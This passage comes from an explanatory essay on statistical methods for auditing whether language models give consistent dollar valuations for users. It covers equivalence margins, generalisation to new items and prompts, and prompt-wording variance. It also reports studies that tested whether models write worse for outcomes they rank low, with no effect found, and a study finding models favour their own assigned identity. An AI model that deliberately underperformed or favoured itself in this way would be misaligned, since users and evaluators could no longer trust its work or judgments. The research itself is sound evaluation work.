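For Qwen's rent-focused apartment group, the 95% upper limit on the persistent lack of fit is about $60. For Claude's, it is about $30 at any noise level its p-value allows. With a tolerance of $40 a month, Claude would pass and Qwen would not, the reverse of the audit's result. The replies are too noisy to show which model is more consistent, and it may still be Qwen, because its persistent lack of fit could also be zero.

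These limits depend on the assumption of equal variances. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) proposes a bootstrap method for comparing whole probability distributions, and its main idea would also work here. The method uses the triangle inequality, the rule that one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two combined. The persistent lack of fit therefore can't exceed the observed T plus the lack of fit due to chance. The audit's 2,000 simulated values of T already show how large the chance part can be, so anyone with those values could calculate the limit without making another call.

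If σ is $384, 95% of Qwen's simulated values should be below about $85, which gives a limit of about $152. Claude's limit would be at most about $52, so Claude might no longer pass at $40. Liu and Gandy found a similar trade-off in their own tests, where the bootstrap protected better against false claims of equivalence but had less power to confirm true ones.

Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that the answers are inconsistent either. In one of Jak and colleagues' examples, a model that fits almost perfectly has only a 12.4% chance of passing because the sample is too small. Even if Qwen's persistent lack of fit were zero, researchers would need about 50 replies per query for an 80% chance of showing that it was below $40. They would need more replies the closer the true figure was to $40.

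Claims about compressed language models, which are smaller versions of existing models, often have the same weakness. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed about as well as the original. None had a numerical tolerance set in advance. Singh also compared two compressed versions of one model, and their scores on 1,000 maths questions differed by 0.58 percentage points. But showing that they were within two points of each other would have required about 2,730 questions.

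### Who decides how much disagreement is acceptable?

An equivalence test only shows that the disagreement is below the chosen tolerance. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) points out that such tolerances are often hard to justify, and therefore asks whether researchers should treat equivalence as a matter of passing a test.

The developer of a shopping agent can base the tolerance on the purchase. If the apartments on a renter's shortlist usually differ by about $100 a month in value net of rent, an error of $10 will seldom change the choice, but an error of $80 often could. If the software also uses the stored value as a spending limit, the developer should consider how much the renter would mind overpaying. With a T of $40 over 39 queries, one answer could still be wrong by $250 or more, so a developer who can't accept that needs a separate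 limit for individual comparisons.

Lakens suggests that when researchers have no theoretical or practical reason to choose a particular tolerance, they can use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. This would be a bad rule for comparing language models. On the estimates above, it would give Qwen a tolerance of about $86 and Claude a tolerance of less than $24, so the test would be easier for the noisier model. Every model considered for the same task should meet the same tolerance.

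Researchers can also report the upper limit and let readers compare it with their own tolerance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this and gives the tightest margin its data support. A developer would find "below about $60 a month" more useful than "p = 0.379". However, someone who wants to choose Qwen could see the figure and then decide that $60 is negligible. The limit would still be correct, but that judgment would be hard to trust, which is a good reason to set the tolerance first.

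### Too many replies can cause the opposite error

The audit tests whether the averages fit one utility function exactly, and no real model's averages are likely to. If the replies to each apartment query had a standard deviation of $20, about 300 replies per query would be enough to detect a persistent $1 misfit four times out of five, even though a renter would have no reason to care about a difference that small.

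This can happen even with 15 replies if they vary little. Under the price-focused flight utterance, Gemini 3.5 Flash failed with a T of only $4.4, or 1.2% of the average listed price. That is probably negligible for an agent choosing between a $220 fare and a $360 one. It could matter if two flights were almost equally good, but then the traveller would lose little from the wrong choice.

*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, addresses this with an equivalence test. The puzzles were meant to be equally difficult in both languages, and the test allowed a difference of 10 percentage points in a model's accuracy. Four models had a statistically detectable difference, but none exceeded 4.8 points, so all four passed. Ten points is a generous allowance. Because it is stated, readers can dispute it directly, and someone who cared about a gap of four points could reasonably reject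 the conclusion.

This is why Ford and colleagues report T in dollars alongside the p-values. For P1 and P2, they also report lower confidence limits on the size of each disagreement. A lower limit can show that a disagreement is at least $50, say, but showing that it is no more than $10 requires an upper limit. Ford and colleagues set no tolerance and give no confidence interval for T, so their audit can provide strong evidence that a model is inconsistent but can't show that it is consistent enough to use.

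### What a pass could establish at most

A pass does not prove that one utility function reproduces the average answers to the tested queries. In Qwen's apartment results, the rent-focused group passed, but its persistent lack of fit could be $60 a month or more. Taken literally, Ford and colleagues imply otherwise when they write in their introduction that a pass "would establish representability only for the audited finite items, queries, and prompt semantics".

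The sentence would be correct if the researchers knew each query's long-run average exactly. T would then contain no noise, and a T of zero would mean that one utility function reproduced every average. But with 15 replies per query, the researchers can only estimate those averages, and how much a pass shows depends on how precise the estimates are.

Ford and colleagues seem to understand this. Their formula for the expected square of T separates noise from persistent error, and they say that passing a P1 or P2 comparison doesn't establish consistency across the whole group. The sentence itself adds that a pass would not extend to unseen items or prompts, so it is meant to warn against claiming too much. It is best read as meaning that a pass could show, at most, representability for the tested queries, and whether it shows even that depends on the noise.

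Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the sentence, because every model failed in at least one group. The distinction matters more to developers who follow their advice to repeat the audit and choose a more self-consistent model. If a developer counted failed groups, Qwen would look best, with four against nine for each of the other models. Ranking by T would avoid rewarding noise but would count Qwen's noise as inconsistency. A fairer comparison would estimate each model's persistent lack of fit, with an upper limit, and report the spread of single replies separately.

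## Does a result for the tested items hold for new items or new questions?

Noise is one reason a pass can mislead. But even if researchers knew the exact long-run average answer to every tested query, and one utility function reproduced them all, that function might not fit the answer to a new question.

Take flights X and Y again. X costs $200 and Y costs $300. The item queries return $260 and $340, the offer-pair query from X to Y returns −$20, and all three answers fit. Now add flight Z, listed at $350, and suppose that the offer-pair query from Y to Z returns +$45. Y leaves the user $40 better off, so Z must leave her $85 better off, which means that

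U(Z) = $350 + $40 + $45 = $435.

No other answer involves Z, so nothing contradicts this value. If the model had returned −$200 instead, a value of $190 would have fitted equally well.

The researchers then send the item query for Z, and the model returns $400. At that value, Z would leave the user only $50 better off, and the offer-pair answer should have been +$10. No utility function reproduces all five answers. The closest one values X at about $256, Y at $331 and Z at $413, with a lack of fit of about $9.60. It also doesn't match the three answers about X and Y, although those answers are still consistent with each other.

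The contradiction also affects what the user buys. If Z is worth $435 to her, it is the best of the three flights. If it is worth $400, she should take X, which leaves her $60 better off.

### Which sets of answers can fail?

We can represent each flight as a dot, with another dot for buying nothing. An item query is a line between a flight and the "nothing" dot, and an offer-pair query is a line between two flights. After we adjust for the listed prices, each line represents a difference in value. The difference is $260 from nothing to X, $80 from X to Y, and $95 from Y to Z.

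Ford and colleagues use a similar diagram, with offers as the dots, to show that one utility function can reproduce a set of offer-pair averages exactly when the differences around every loop add up to zero. The same rule works with the "nothing" dot included. Going from nothing to X, then to Y and back to nothing gives 260 + 80 − 340 = 0. The first query about Z creates no new loop, because it adds a line to a dot that no other line reaches. The item query for Z does create one, and the differences around it add up to 340 + 95 − 400 = 35, not zero.

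Queries that form no loop therefore cannot fail, whatever the model returns. A developer who sends one item query for each of 500 flights will get a perfect fit even if the answers are random numbers.

When the queries link every item to the "nothing" dot, the number of independent loops equals the number of queries minus the number of items. Each utterance in the audit therefore has 19 loops for flights, 18 for apartments and 20 for hotels. A new flight adds one free value, so its first query can't break a fit, but each further query linking it to the tested flights can.

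### How much did the audit cover?

The table shows how many of the possible questions Ford and colleagues asked under each utterance. The order of a pair matters because the query from X to Y is a different prompt from the query from Y to X.

| | Offers | Possible ordered pairs | Offer-pair queries | Items with an item query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 21 | 420 | 30 (7%) | 8 of 19 |
| Apartments | 21 | 420 | 30 (7%) | 9 of 21 |
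| Hotels | 9 | 72 | 20 (28%) | 3 of 3 |

Eleven of the 19 flights had no item query. Even if a flight group had fitted perfectly, the model's direct valuation of any of those eleven could have broken the fit, as it did for Z.

Testing all 420 ordered pairs and all 19 item queries for a single flight utterance would have required 439 queries. At 15 replies each, that is 6,585 calls, more than the 4,500 that the whole audit used for each model. Those queries would have formed 420 independent loops, compared with the 19 that Ford and colleagues tested.

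Even 439 queries would cover the flights only at the audit's prices, so a fare sale would create offers that none of the queries included.

Researchers can use the fitted values to predict answers to questions they haven't asked. In the example, the values before the item query for Z were $260, $340 and $435, which imply that the offer-pair query from X to Z should return 85 − 60, or +$25. Researchers can check this by sending that query. The earlier answers don't guarantee the result, because the model answers each prompt separately and could return +$60 instead.

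### Predicting the value of a new flight

The fitted values make no such prediction about a flight outside the set, because the audit doesn't tie an item's value to its features. Suppose the values are $340 for a five-hour flight, $295 for a 6.5-hour flight and $250 for an eight-hour flight, all on the same airline. A seven-hour flight on that airline could be worth $280, $20 or $900 without contradicting any of them.

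A formula based on features would make a prediction. These three values lie on a straight line,

U = $490 − $30 × hours,

which puts the seven-hour flight at $280. It also puts a ten-hour flight at $190. If the model returns $80 for that flight, perhaps because such a long trip would mean travelling overnight, the prediction is wrong by $110. The model's four answers are still consistent with one another, since a utility function can have any shape. Only the straight line has failed.

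A formula makes the consistency test stricter but harder to interpret. With three airlines, for example, a linear formula for flights would need four numbers: a constant, a rate per hour and two adjustments for the airline. Fitting four numbers to 38 queries leaves 34 independent conditions instead of 19. If the test then rejected consistency, the reason might be only that the formula was too crude. The audit rules out that explanation by using free values instead of a formula.

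Weaker assumptions give vaguer predictions that are less likely to be wrong. For example, if we assume only that a shorter flight is never worth less than an otherwise identical longer one, the seven-hour flight must be worth between $250 and $295. The Gaussian process in LILO, the system that labels pairs of outcomes for a user, also makes a moderate assumption, that similar outcomes usually have similar utilities. Its predictions are less certain for outcomes unlike any in its data.

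To test a formula on new items, researchers must leave whole flights out of the fit, not just some of the questions about them. They could collect item-query answers for all 19 flights, fit the formula to the answers about 15 of them and predict the values of the other four. If free values reproduced every answer but the predictions were off by $60, the error would come from the formula. A shopping agent that used the formula to rank flights it had never asked about would then be unreliable, even though the model's answers were consistent.

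### What theory says about choices nobody has observed

Researchers often justify using a utility function by citing a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1954. As Ford and colleagues summarise it, a person's preferences over a countable set of items have a utility function if they are complete (she can compare any two items) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C).

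Both conditions concern every pair in the set, but the audit covered 7% of the ordered pairs of flight offers. The theorem guarantees only a ranking, so if the user ranks the offers Z, X, Y, net values of $85, $60 and $40 represent her preferences, and so do 3, 2 and 1. When a fourth flight becomes available, the theorem applies to the larger set only if her comparisons with that flight are also complete and transitive.

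Other results start from a finite list of choices. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using such results to evaluate language models. One is Afriat's theorem, for which Andrews cites Sydney Afriat (1967) and Hal Varian (1982). Suppose a shopper spends a budget on several goods at given prices. If she buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. Her choices fit a utility function if and only if no chain of these comparisons ranks one basket at least as high as another that she bought when the first cost strictly less.

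This condition is both necessary and sufficient, so a model that meets it can't fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same data. Andrews limits the guarantee to the choices already collected and notes that many utility functions may fit them.

Varian also considered what such data imply about a choice that nobody has observed. The new choice must be consistent with the observed ones, which usually leaves a range of possibilities. Suppose a shopper has $10, coffee and tea cost $1 a packet, and she buys six packets of coffee and four of tea. Coffee then rises to $2 and her budget to $16, so she can still just afford her old basket. If she now bought seven packets of coffee and two of tea, her two choices would conflict, because she could have bought that basket for $9 the first time but chose the old one. The same reasoning rules out any basket with more than six packets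 of coffee, but any number from zero to six would be consistent with her first choice.

This prediction is possible because coffee comes in quantities and the theorem assumes that more is better. In the audit, nothing comparable connects a new flight to the flights already tested. Predictions about new items always require some such assumption, either a full formula or just that shorter flights are better.

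Easy tests can also make a model look more consistent than it would be on a wider range of questions. Andrews describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's spending choices scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 normally means complete consistency. The study used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and Andrews suggests that richer problems could be more demanding.

### What one failure refutes

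If one utility function reproduces 38 answers, it also reproduces any ten of them, so every part of a consistent set is also consistent. Adding answers to an inconsistent set therefore can't make it consistent.

One rejection can therefore refute a very broad claim. GPT-5.5 failed the test under the time-focused flight utterance. Unless that result was a false alarm, no quasi-linear utility function can reproduce every answer GPT-5.5 would give about flights under that utterance and those templates, even if the model passed on a thousand other flights.

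But the rejection doesn't show that other sets of items would fail. The five answers about X, Y and Z are inconsistent, but the three about X and Y are consistent. Answers about ten other flights might be consistent too.

In their abstract, Ford and colleagues suggest that a single utility function can't faithfully summarise preference judgments derived from language models. Their audit refutes the claim that such judgments are always consistent, since 49 of the 54 audit groups failed. The audit covered flights, apartments and hotels, so extending this result to headphones or restaurant bookings is a guess, though it seems a reasonable one because all six models failed in at least one group. The 49 in 54 figure is not an estimate of how often models would fail on real searches, because Ford and colleagues constructed the items to make the comparisons clear and didn't sample them from a market.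 They recommend repeating the audit with items and price changes from the intended application.

### New comparisons between familiar outcomes

Several studies have tested whether a fitted utility function predicts choices that researchers left out of the fit, mostly for models' own preferences rather than judgments for a user. The best-known work in this area is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They used a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented pairs in both orders and fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

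P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)],

where Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but in the largest models the estimated probability was below 1%. They concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and that these become more coherent as models grow.

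That result wasn't guaranteed, because choices among the same outcomes could have been inconsistent, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. But each outcome has its own μ and σ², so the fitted utilities have the same limitation as the audit's free values and can't predict choices involving an outcome outside the 500 tested.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the same method with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes. Three sets involved saving people or animals, grouped by religion, nationality or species, and the fourth contained government policies. The researchers held out 5% of the pairs, fitted utilities to comparisons drawn from the rest, and predicted the held-out choices. On average, 94.4% of the predictions were correct, ranging from 88.9% to 100% across the 28 combinations of model and outcome set.

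The researchers held out pairs rather than whole outcomes, so the outcomes in these predictions were not new. Each set had between 136 and 168 outcomes. With 150 outcomes, each one belongs to 149 pairs, of which about seven would be held out on average, so the fit could use many other comparisons involving the same outcome. The 94.4% therefore shows that the utilities predict answers to new questions about familiar outcomes, much like the query from X to Z in the flight example, but not that they would predict choices about a new outcome.

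Some of those questions were also easy. The religion set includes outcomes that save one person and others that save 1,000, so always choosing the larger number would often give the right prediction. Accuracy was highest for this set (98.6%) and lowest for policies (92.1%), which had no such numbers. But 92.1% is far better than chance, so the utilities must capture more than a preference for large numbers.

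Predicting a choice is also easier than predicting a dollar amount. The audit's two kinds of query gave conflicting amounts far more often than conflicting answers about which offer was better, so a model could do very well on a test like Zhou and Ackerman's and still give inconsistent dollar values.

### New outcomes, and the dispute over *Utility Engineering*

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that the real test is whether preferences extend to new cases, and that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of preferences proves little. To create new cases, they took outcomes from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Each outcome and its six variants form a ladder of statements that differ in one desirable or undesirable property. Human reviewers corrected some of the ladders,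 and the researchers then dropped any whose order GPT-5.5 didn't reliably recognise, which left 100.

Each model compared every statement on a ladder 20 times with each of 30 fixed alternatives. As the statement improves, the model should never become less likely to choose it over the same alternative. For example, a model should choose a seven-hour flight over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses an otherwise identical eight-hour flight. Ajayi and colleagues can therefore test new outcomes without a formula, because they need to know only which version is better, not by how much.

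For each model, the test produces 3,000 series of seven probabilities. The table shows the share in which the probability never fell.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are. They also dispute the role of scale, since Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions. All three models did better when allowed to reason first.

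The test is very strict, because a series fails if the probability drops from 0.50 to 0.48 at a single step. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, since a probability that stays at zero never falls. The failure rate therefore isn't the share of choices that were wrong, and a model could improve its score by becoming more extreme instead of more coherent.

Zhou and Ackerman found a seemingly opposite result. Within each religion, species or nationality, their fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. But a difference between 1 and 60 is easier to recognise than a difference between two descriptions. Each fitted utility also combines many comparisons, so small reversals can cancel out, whereas Ajayi and colleagues check every series separately. Software benefits from that cancelling if it stores a fitted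 value, but not if it relies on a single comparison.

The two sides are partly making different claims. The near absence of cycles among the original 500 outcomes could be real even if the models respond erratically to variations on those outcomes. The ladder results, however, count against the stronger claim that models have a general value system from which we could predict their preferences about new outcomes. Andrews cites these results and calls the strength of the original finding contested.

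Ladders could also be useful in a preference audit. Researchers could ask for the user's willingness to pay for the same flight at eight, seven, six and five hours. If the value fell as the flight got shorter, that would be hard to justify for almost any traveller, and it would be a reason to be wary of using any formula to estimate values between the tested durations. The audit's free values allow such a drop, so a model could pass Ford and colleagues' test even if it valued a five-hour flight less than an eight-hour one.

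### From answers to actions

A utility function may also fail to predict behaviour in a different kind of task. Zhou and Ackerman asked the same seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other models then compared the two pieces of writing without being told which outcome each prompt had offered.

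Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the writing for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The models were able to write better. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct instruction to try harder, the panel preferred the resulting writing 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations.

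The rankings predicted further choices between outcomes but not the quality of the models' writing, so researchers can't assume a utility function will predict behaviour outside the kind of question they used to fit it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that a model is motivated by what it chooses. The result doesn't make the choices inconsistent, since a good assistant should arguably translate a passage equally well whichever charity benefits.

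Similarly, a model's answer to a general question can differ from its choice in a specific scenario. For example, in *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether people put looks ahead of financial success when choosing a partner. They then had the models, in the role of Peter, choose between a woman of average appearance who earned $90,000 and a very attractive one who earned $70,000. Across all their questions, the probability of following a principle changed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash between the general question and the scenarios.

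Some of these changes may be reasonable. Peter doesn't have to want what most people want, and a principle can give way when the stakes change. For example, if a traveller says that a short trip is her main priority, a model could rate time as more important to her than money and still sensibly reject a flight that costs $800 more and saves ten minutes. Asking the model about her priorities in general is therefore a poor substitute for asking it about the actual flights.

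For a shopping agent, the most useful check would compare the model's valuations with its purchases. Researchers could collect the model's dollar values for a set of flights, then give it the same utterance and let it book one. They could count how often it booked the flight with the highest value net of price, and how many dollars of value the user lost when it didn't. If they included flights that the model had never valued and predicted those values with a formula, they could also see whether the agent's mistakes came mainly from the formula or from the difference between valuing and booking.

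## How could a study support claims about prompts and utterances it did not test?

Ford and colleagues used one template for each kind of query and three utterances for each domain. They warn that paraphrases and real users' requests may give different results. To support a claim about either, researchers have to define the population of prompts the claim covers and draw a sample from it.

For utterances, the population might be every first message that customers type into one flight-booking assistant this year. A researcher with access to the company's logs could sample those messages at random. Templates are harder to sample because nobody keeps a log of every wording a developer might have written. Mohammadi's study defined a very small population, the 1,024 wordings that ten edits can produce, and tested them all. Its results describe that population exactly but provide little evidence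 about a template someone writes from scratch.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark named this problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. In it, one researcher believes people handle nouns better than verbs in some task, such as spelling, and another believes the opposite. In fact there is no difference.

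One researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds that nouns are significantly easier. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results would hold up with new participants tested on the same words, because any short list of nouns will happen to be a little easier or harder than any short list of verbs. Testing more people on those words would only make each researcher more confident of a false conclusion.

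Both researchers treated the words as a fixed effect, which is appropriate when the conclusion concerns only the words tested. But their conclusions were about nouns and verbs in general, so they should have treated the words as a random effect, meaning a sample from a larger population that could have contained different words. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind to see how often the standard tests find a difference that isn't there. In extreme cases, tests that allow for chance in only the people or only the words found such a difference at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time with a 5% threshold.

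Ball and colleagues found the same problem in tests of GPT-4. They asked it to count how often "mango" appears in a list of 20 words, using 500 random lists. It was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when a slightly reworded question came after it. The usual margin of error for the first figure is about 4 points either way. That accounts for the choice of lists but not the choice of wording, and the same would be true for newer models, even though they may count much better.

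In a preference audit, the template corresponds to the list of nouns, and the repeated replies to the participants. Psychologists now commonly use mixed-effects models, which estimate fixed and random effects together. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the same approach to a benchmark of mathematical reasoning in language models.

### Fifteen calls to one wording, or one call to each of fifteen

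Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, turns this idea into a way of planning studies. Researchers first run a generalisability study to estimate how much of the variation in a measurement comes from each source, such as the items, the wording and chance. They then use those estimates in a decision study to predict how precise other designs would be.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the theory to language models. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random and the model as fixed, because researchers usually choose a model on purpose and don't want to generalise to models at large. For a single item query, Messing's formula reduces to

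SE² = σ_w²/V + σ_c²/(V × R),

where SE is the standard error of the average answer over the whole population of wordings. V is the number of wordings tested and R the number of calls to each. σ_w is the standard deviation of the wordings' long-run averages, and σ_c is the standard deviation of replies to the same wording.

Suppose σ_w is $20 and σ_c is $30.

| Wordings | Calls to each | Total calls | Standard error |
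|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | $21.4 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | $20.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | $13.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | $11.8 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | $9.3 |

More calls to one wording cannot bring the standard error below $20, because they reduce only the second term, which reflects variation between calls that use the same wording. One call to each of fifteen wordings gives an estimate more than twice as precise as fifteen calls to one wording.

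A researcher who used one wording would calculate a standard error of only 30/√15, or $7.7, because repeated replies give no information about other wordings.

Making only one call to each wording also has a drawback. The 15 replies would have a standard deviation of about $36, and the researcher couldn't tell how much of it came from the wording and how much from chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with a single output per prompt can overstate the effect of prompts for this reason. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which covers the design of benchmarks scored by a language model, repeats every measurement three times because noise can't be estimated from a single run. A researcher who wants only the average should spread the calls across as many wordings as possible, but one who wants to know how much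 the wording matters needs at least two calls to each.

For a consistency audit, it also matters which answers the wording changes. If a new item-query template raises every answer by $20, the shift cancels out and T doesn't change. But if a new offer-pair template raises every answer by $20, answers that used to agree will conflict, because the direct answer for two flights goes up by $20 while the sum of two steps goes up by $40. So a study of whether consistency carries over to new wordings has to repeat the whole set of queries under each wording and calculate T every time, rather than just compare average answers.

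Prompt wording is sometimes only a small source of error. Messing had three models judge the safety of other models' responses under different prompts. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and prompt wording on its own for less than 0.5%, though another 12.4% came from wording affecting the judges differently. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. But Messing also cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 percentage points.

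An exam question has a right answer, which may make replies to different wordings more alike. The prompt contains no such answer for "the most Ana would pay", so wording could matter more there, but this is a guess. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find out. In the safety example, three prompts and three judges with no repeated calls cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the usual design. Five prompts and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

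### How far three utterances can go

Qwen 3.6 27B passed the audit under all three apartment utterances. Suppose that Ford and colleagues had drawn those three at random from the requests of real apartment hunters. If a share *f* of all such requests would fail the test, the chance of three passes in a row is

(1 − f)³,

which is 5% when *f* is 0.63. With 95% confidence, then, three passes show only that no more than 63% of the population would fail.

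| Random utterances tested, all passing | Upper limit on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The limit applies to the share of utterances that would fail the test, which may be lower than the share that get inconsistent answers. If noise in the replies makes the test miss half of the inconsistent cases, about 10% of utterances could still get inconsistent answers even after 59 passes.

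Even the 63% limit doesn't apply to the audit, because Ford and colleagues wrote the three utterances themselves, to vary the emphasis on price and other features, rather than sampling them at random. The utterances are also tidier than many real requests. None of the nine includes a deadline or a dollar amount, unlike the request in LISTEN's Chicago example. If a third of real users write requests like that, three passes under the audit's utterances are no evidence of how a model would handle those requests.

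The same limitation applies to estimating a failure rate. GPT-5.5 failed under all three flight utterances. If those utterances had been a random sample, the failures would have shown that GPT-5.5 fails under at least 37% of utterances in the population, but because they were hand-written, the share could be lower.

### Fifty ways to ask which name you prefer

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had a language model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. They used all 50 on pairs of numbers, baby names and invented city names, and presented every pair in both orders, which made 20,000 comparisons for each model and type of item. The study concerns the models' own preferences, so its results may not carry over to judgments for a user.

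They then used a mixed-effects model with random effects for prompts and pairs. The prompt accounted for between 1% and 20% of the variance, depending on the model and the type of item, and its effect was statistically significant in 12 of 14 cases. Most of the remaining variance was noise. Even a small share of the variance can be important, because averaging over many pairs reduces the noise but not the effect of the prompt.

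Some of these effects recurred across types of item. A prompt that led the model to favour the first option among baby names was likely to do the same among cities. If that held for shopping, a developer who found that a template inflated the values of flights would have reason to suspect that it also inflated those of apartments. But Blumer and colleagues describe only "some correlation", so the developer would still have to test the template on apartments.

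The clearest example is a prompt that asks which of the two "you would put first". Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose whichever name or number comes first in alphabetical or numerical order. That answer makes sense if the question is about order rather than preference, and people would probably not have accepted the prompt as a paraphrase. Another version asks which number has "a greater intrinsic value", which encourages the model to pick the larger one. Part of the variance that Blumer and colleagues attribute to prompts is therefore due to changes in meaning. But they could not find such an explanation for another outlier, "Please identify your preferred option among these two names."

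Consistency also depended on the prompt. For each prompt, Blumer and colleagues looked for the ranking that agreed with the most choices the model made, then counted the choices that contradicted it. For numbers, only 0.2% of choices contradicted the ranking when the prompt asked which to put first, the question least related to preference, but a third did when it asked which number the model would "personally fancy". A researcher who had tested only one of these prompts would have judged the model either almost perfectly consistent or highly erratic.

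One model generated all 50 paraphrases from one seed question, and it was given its earlier paraphrases each time so that it wouldn't repeat them. They are a wide selection, but they aren't independent draws from the wordings that developers use, which limits what they can represent.

### When a result disappears in a new setting

Researchers can also change a prompt to find out what a result depends on. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names next to each. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o matched "GPT" with the pleasant words and its rival's name with the unpleasant ones for 90% of the words when the rival was Claude and 98% when it was Gemini. A model with no preference would score 50%.

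Lehr and colleagues then repeated the test through OpenAI's programming interface, which most researchers use, with 240 calls for each rival. The figures fell to 51% and 53%, neither distinguishable from chance. The researchers suspected that the model no longer had information about which model it was. On the website, it appears to receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message, which begins by identifying it as ChatGPT. When they added a line identifying it as ChatGPT, the figures rose to 91% and 94%. When they identified it as the rival instead, the figures fell below 1%.

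Extra calls through the programming interface could not have uncovered the effect, because the line that produced it was missing from every prompt. A preference audit could miss an effect in the same way. Ford and colleagues called the models directly, whereas a travel company's assistant might begin every conversation with a page of instructions about its brand and tone. Those instructions are part of the prompt, so a study of deployed assistants should include them.

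Lehr and colleagues also tried other changes across 72 experiments. The preference still followed the assigned identity when they used a made-up model called Kingo and when they tested models from four more families. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased made little difference. But the pattern didn't extend to everything connected with the assigned identity, as GPT-4o favoured Google's chief executive over OpenAI's even when it was told it was ChatGPT.

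These experiments are good evidence for an explanation because each one rules out a rival explanation of the result. They can't show how common the effect is among the prompts people use, since Lehr and colleagues chose the changes for what they would reveal. A random sample of prompts can be used to estimate how often a result holds, but it may not show why the result fails when it does.

### A design that could support a general claim

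In a better study of flights, the researchers would first ask people who are planning a trip to write what they would tell an assistant. They might collect 79 of these utterances, use 20 for development and not look at the other 59 until everything else is settled.

They would also need many versions of the two templates. Developers could write some independently, and a language model could write others. Before any model answers them, a group of people should compare each version with the original and say whether the same traveller could reasonably answer the two with different amounts. The question about which name to put first would fail this check. People's judgment is the right standard for whether two questions mean the same thing, but the study must test whether a model answers them alike, because Ball and colleagues found that people's judgment is a poor guide to that.

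The researchers would have to decide how large a change still counts as a rewording. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three kinds of prompt as samples from a universe of common strategies: a plain prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitates looking up documents. Messing would keep the switch to step-by-step reasoning separate, because it may change what the answers measure. Messing's approach seems better for a shopping agent. The developer decides whether the model reasons first and can test that choice directly, so there is little need to average over it.

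In the pilot, the researchers would combine each of the 20 development utterances with each of ten template versions and ask about the same flights every time. This crossed design would let them separate the effects of utterance, template and flight, and detect templates that cause trouble only with certain utterances. Two calls per query would be enough to separate these effects from noise. The researchers would also use the pilot to determine how many calls the main test needs and to set the largest lack of fit they will accept.

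Testing every combination of 59 utterances, 59 template versions and 38 queries, with 15 calls to each query, would take almost two million calls, which is too expensive for the main test. The researchers could instead give each held-out utterance its own template version and its own set of flights, all drawn at random. Each of the 59 tests would then be an independent draw from the combinations that users might meet. If all 59 passed, the researchers could claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of combinations would fail, and this claim would cover new flights as well as new prompts. If the 59 utterances shared ten templates, the claim would hold only for those ten.

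The table gives the cost for one model, using the audit's number of queries and its 15 calls to each.

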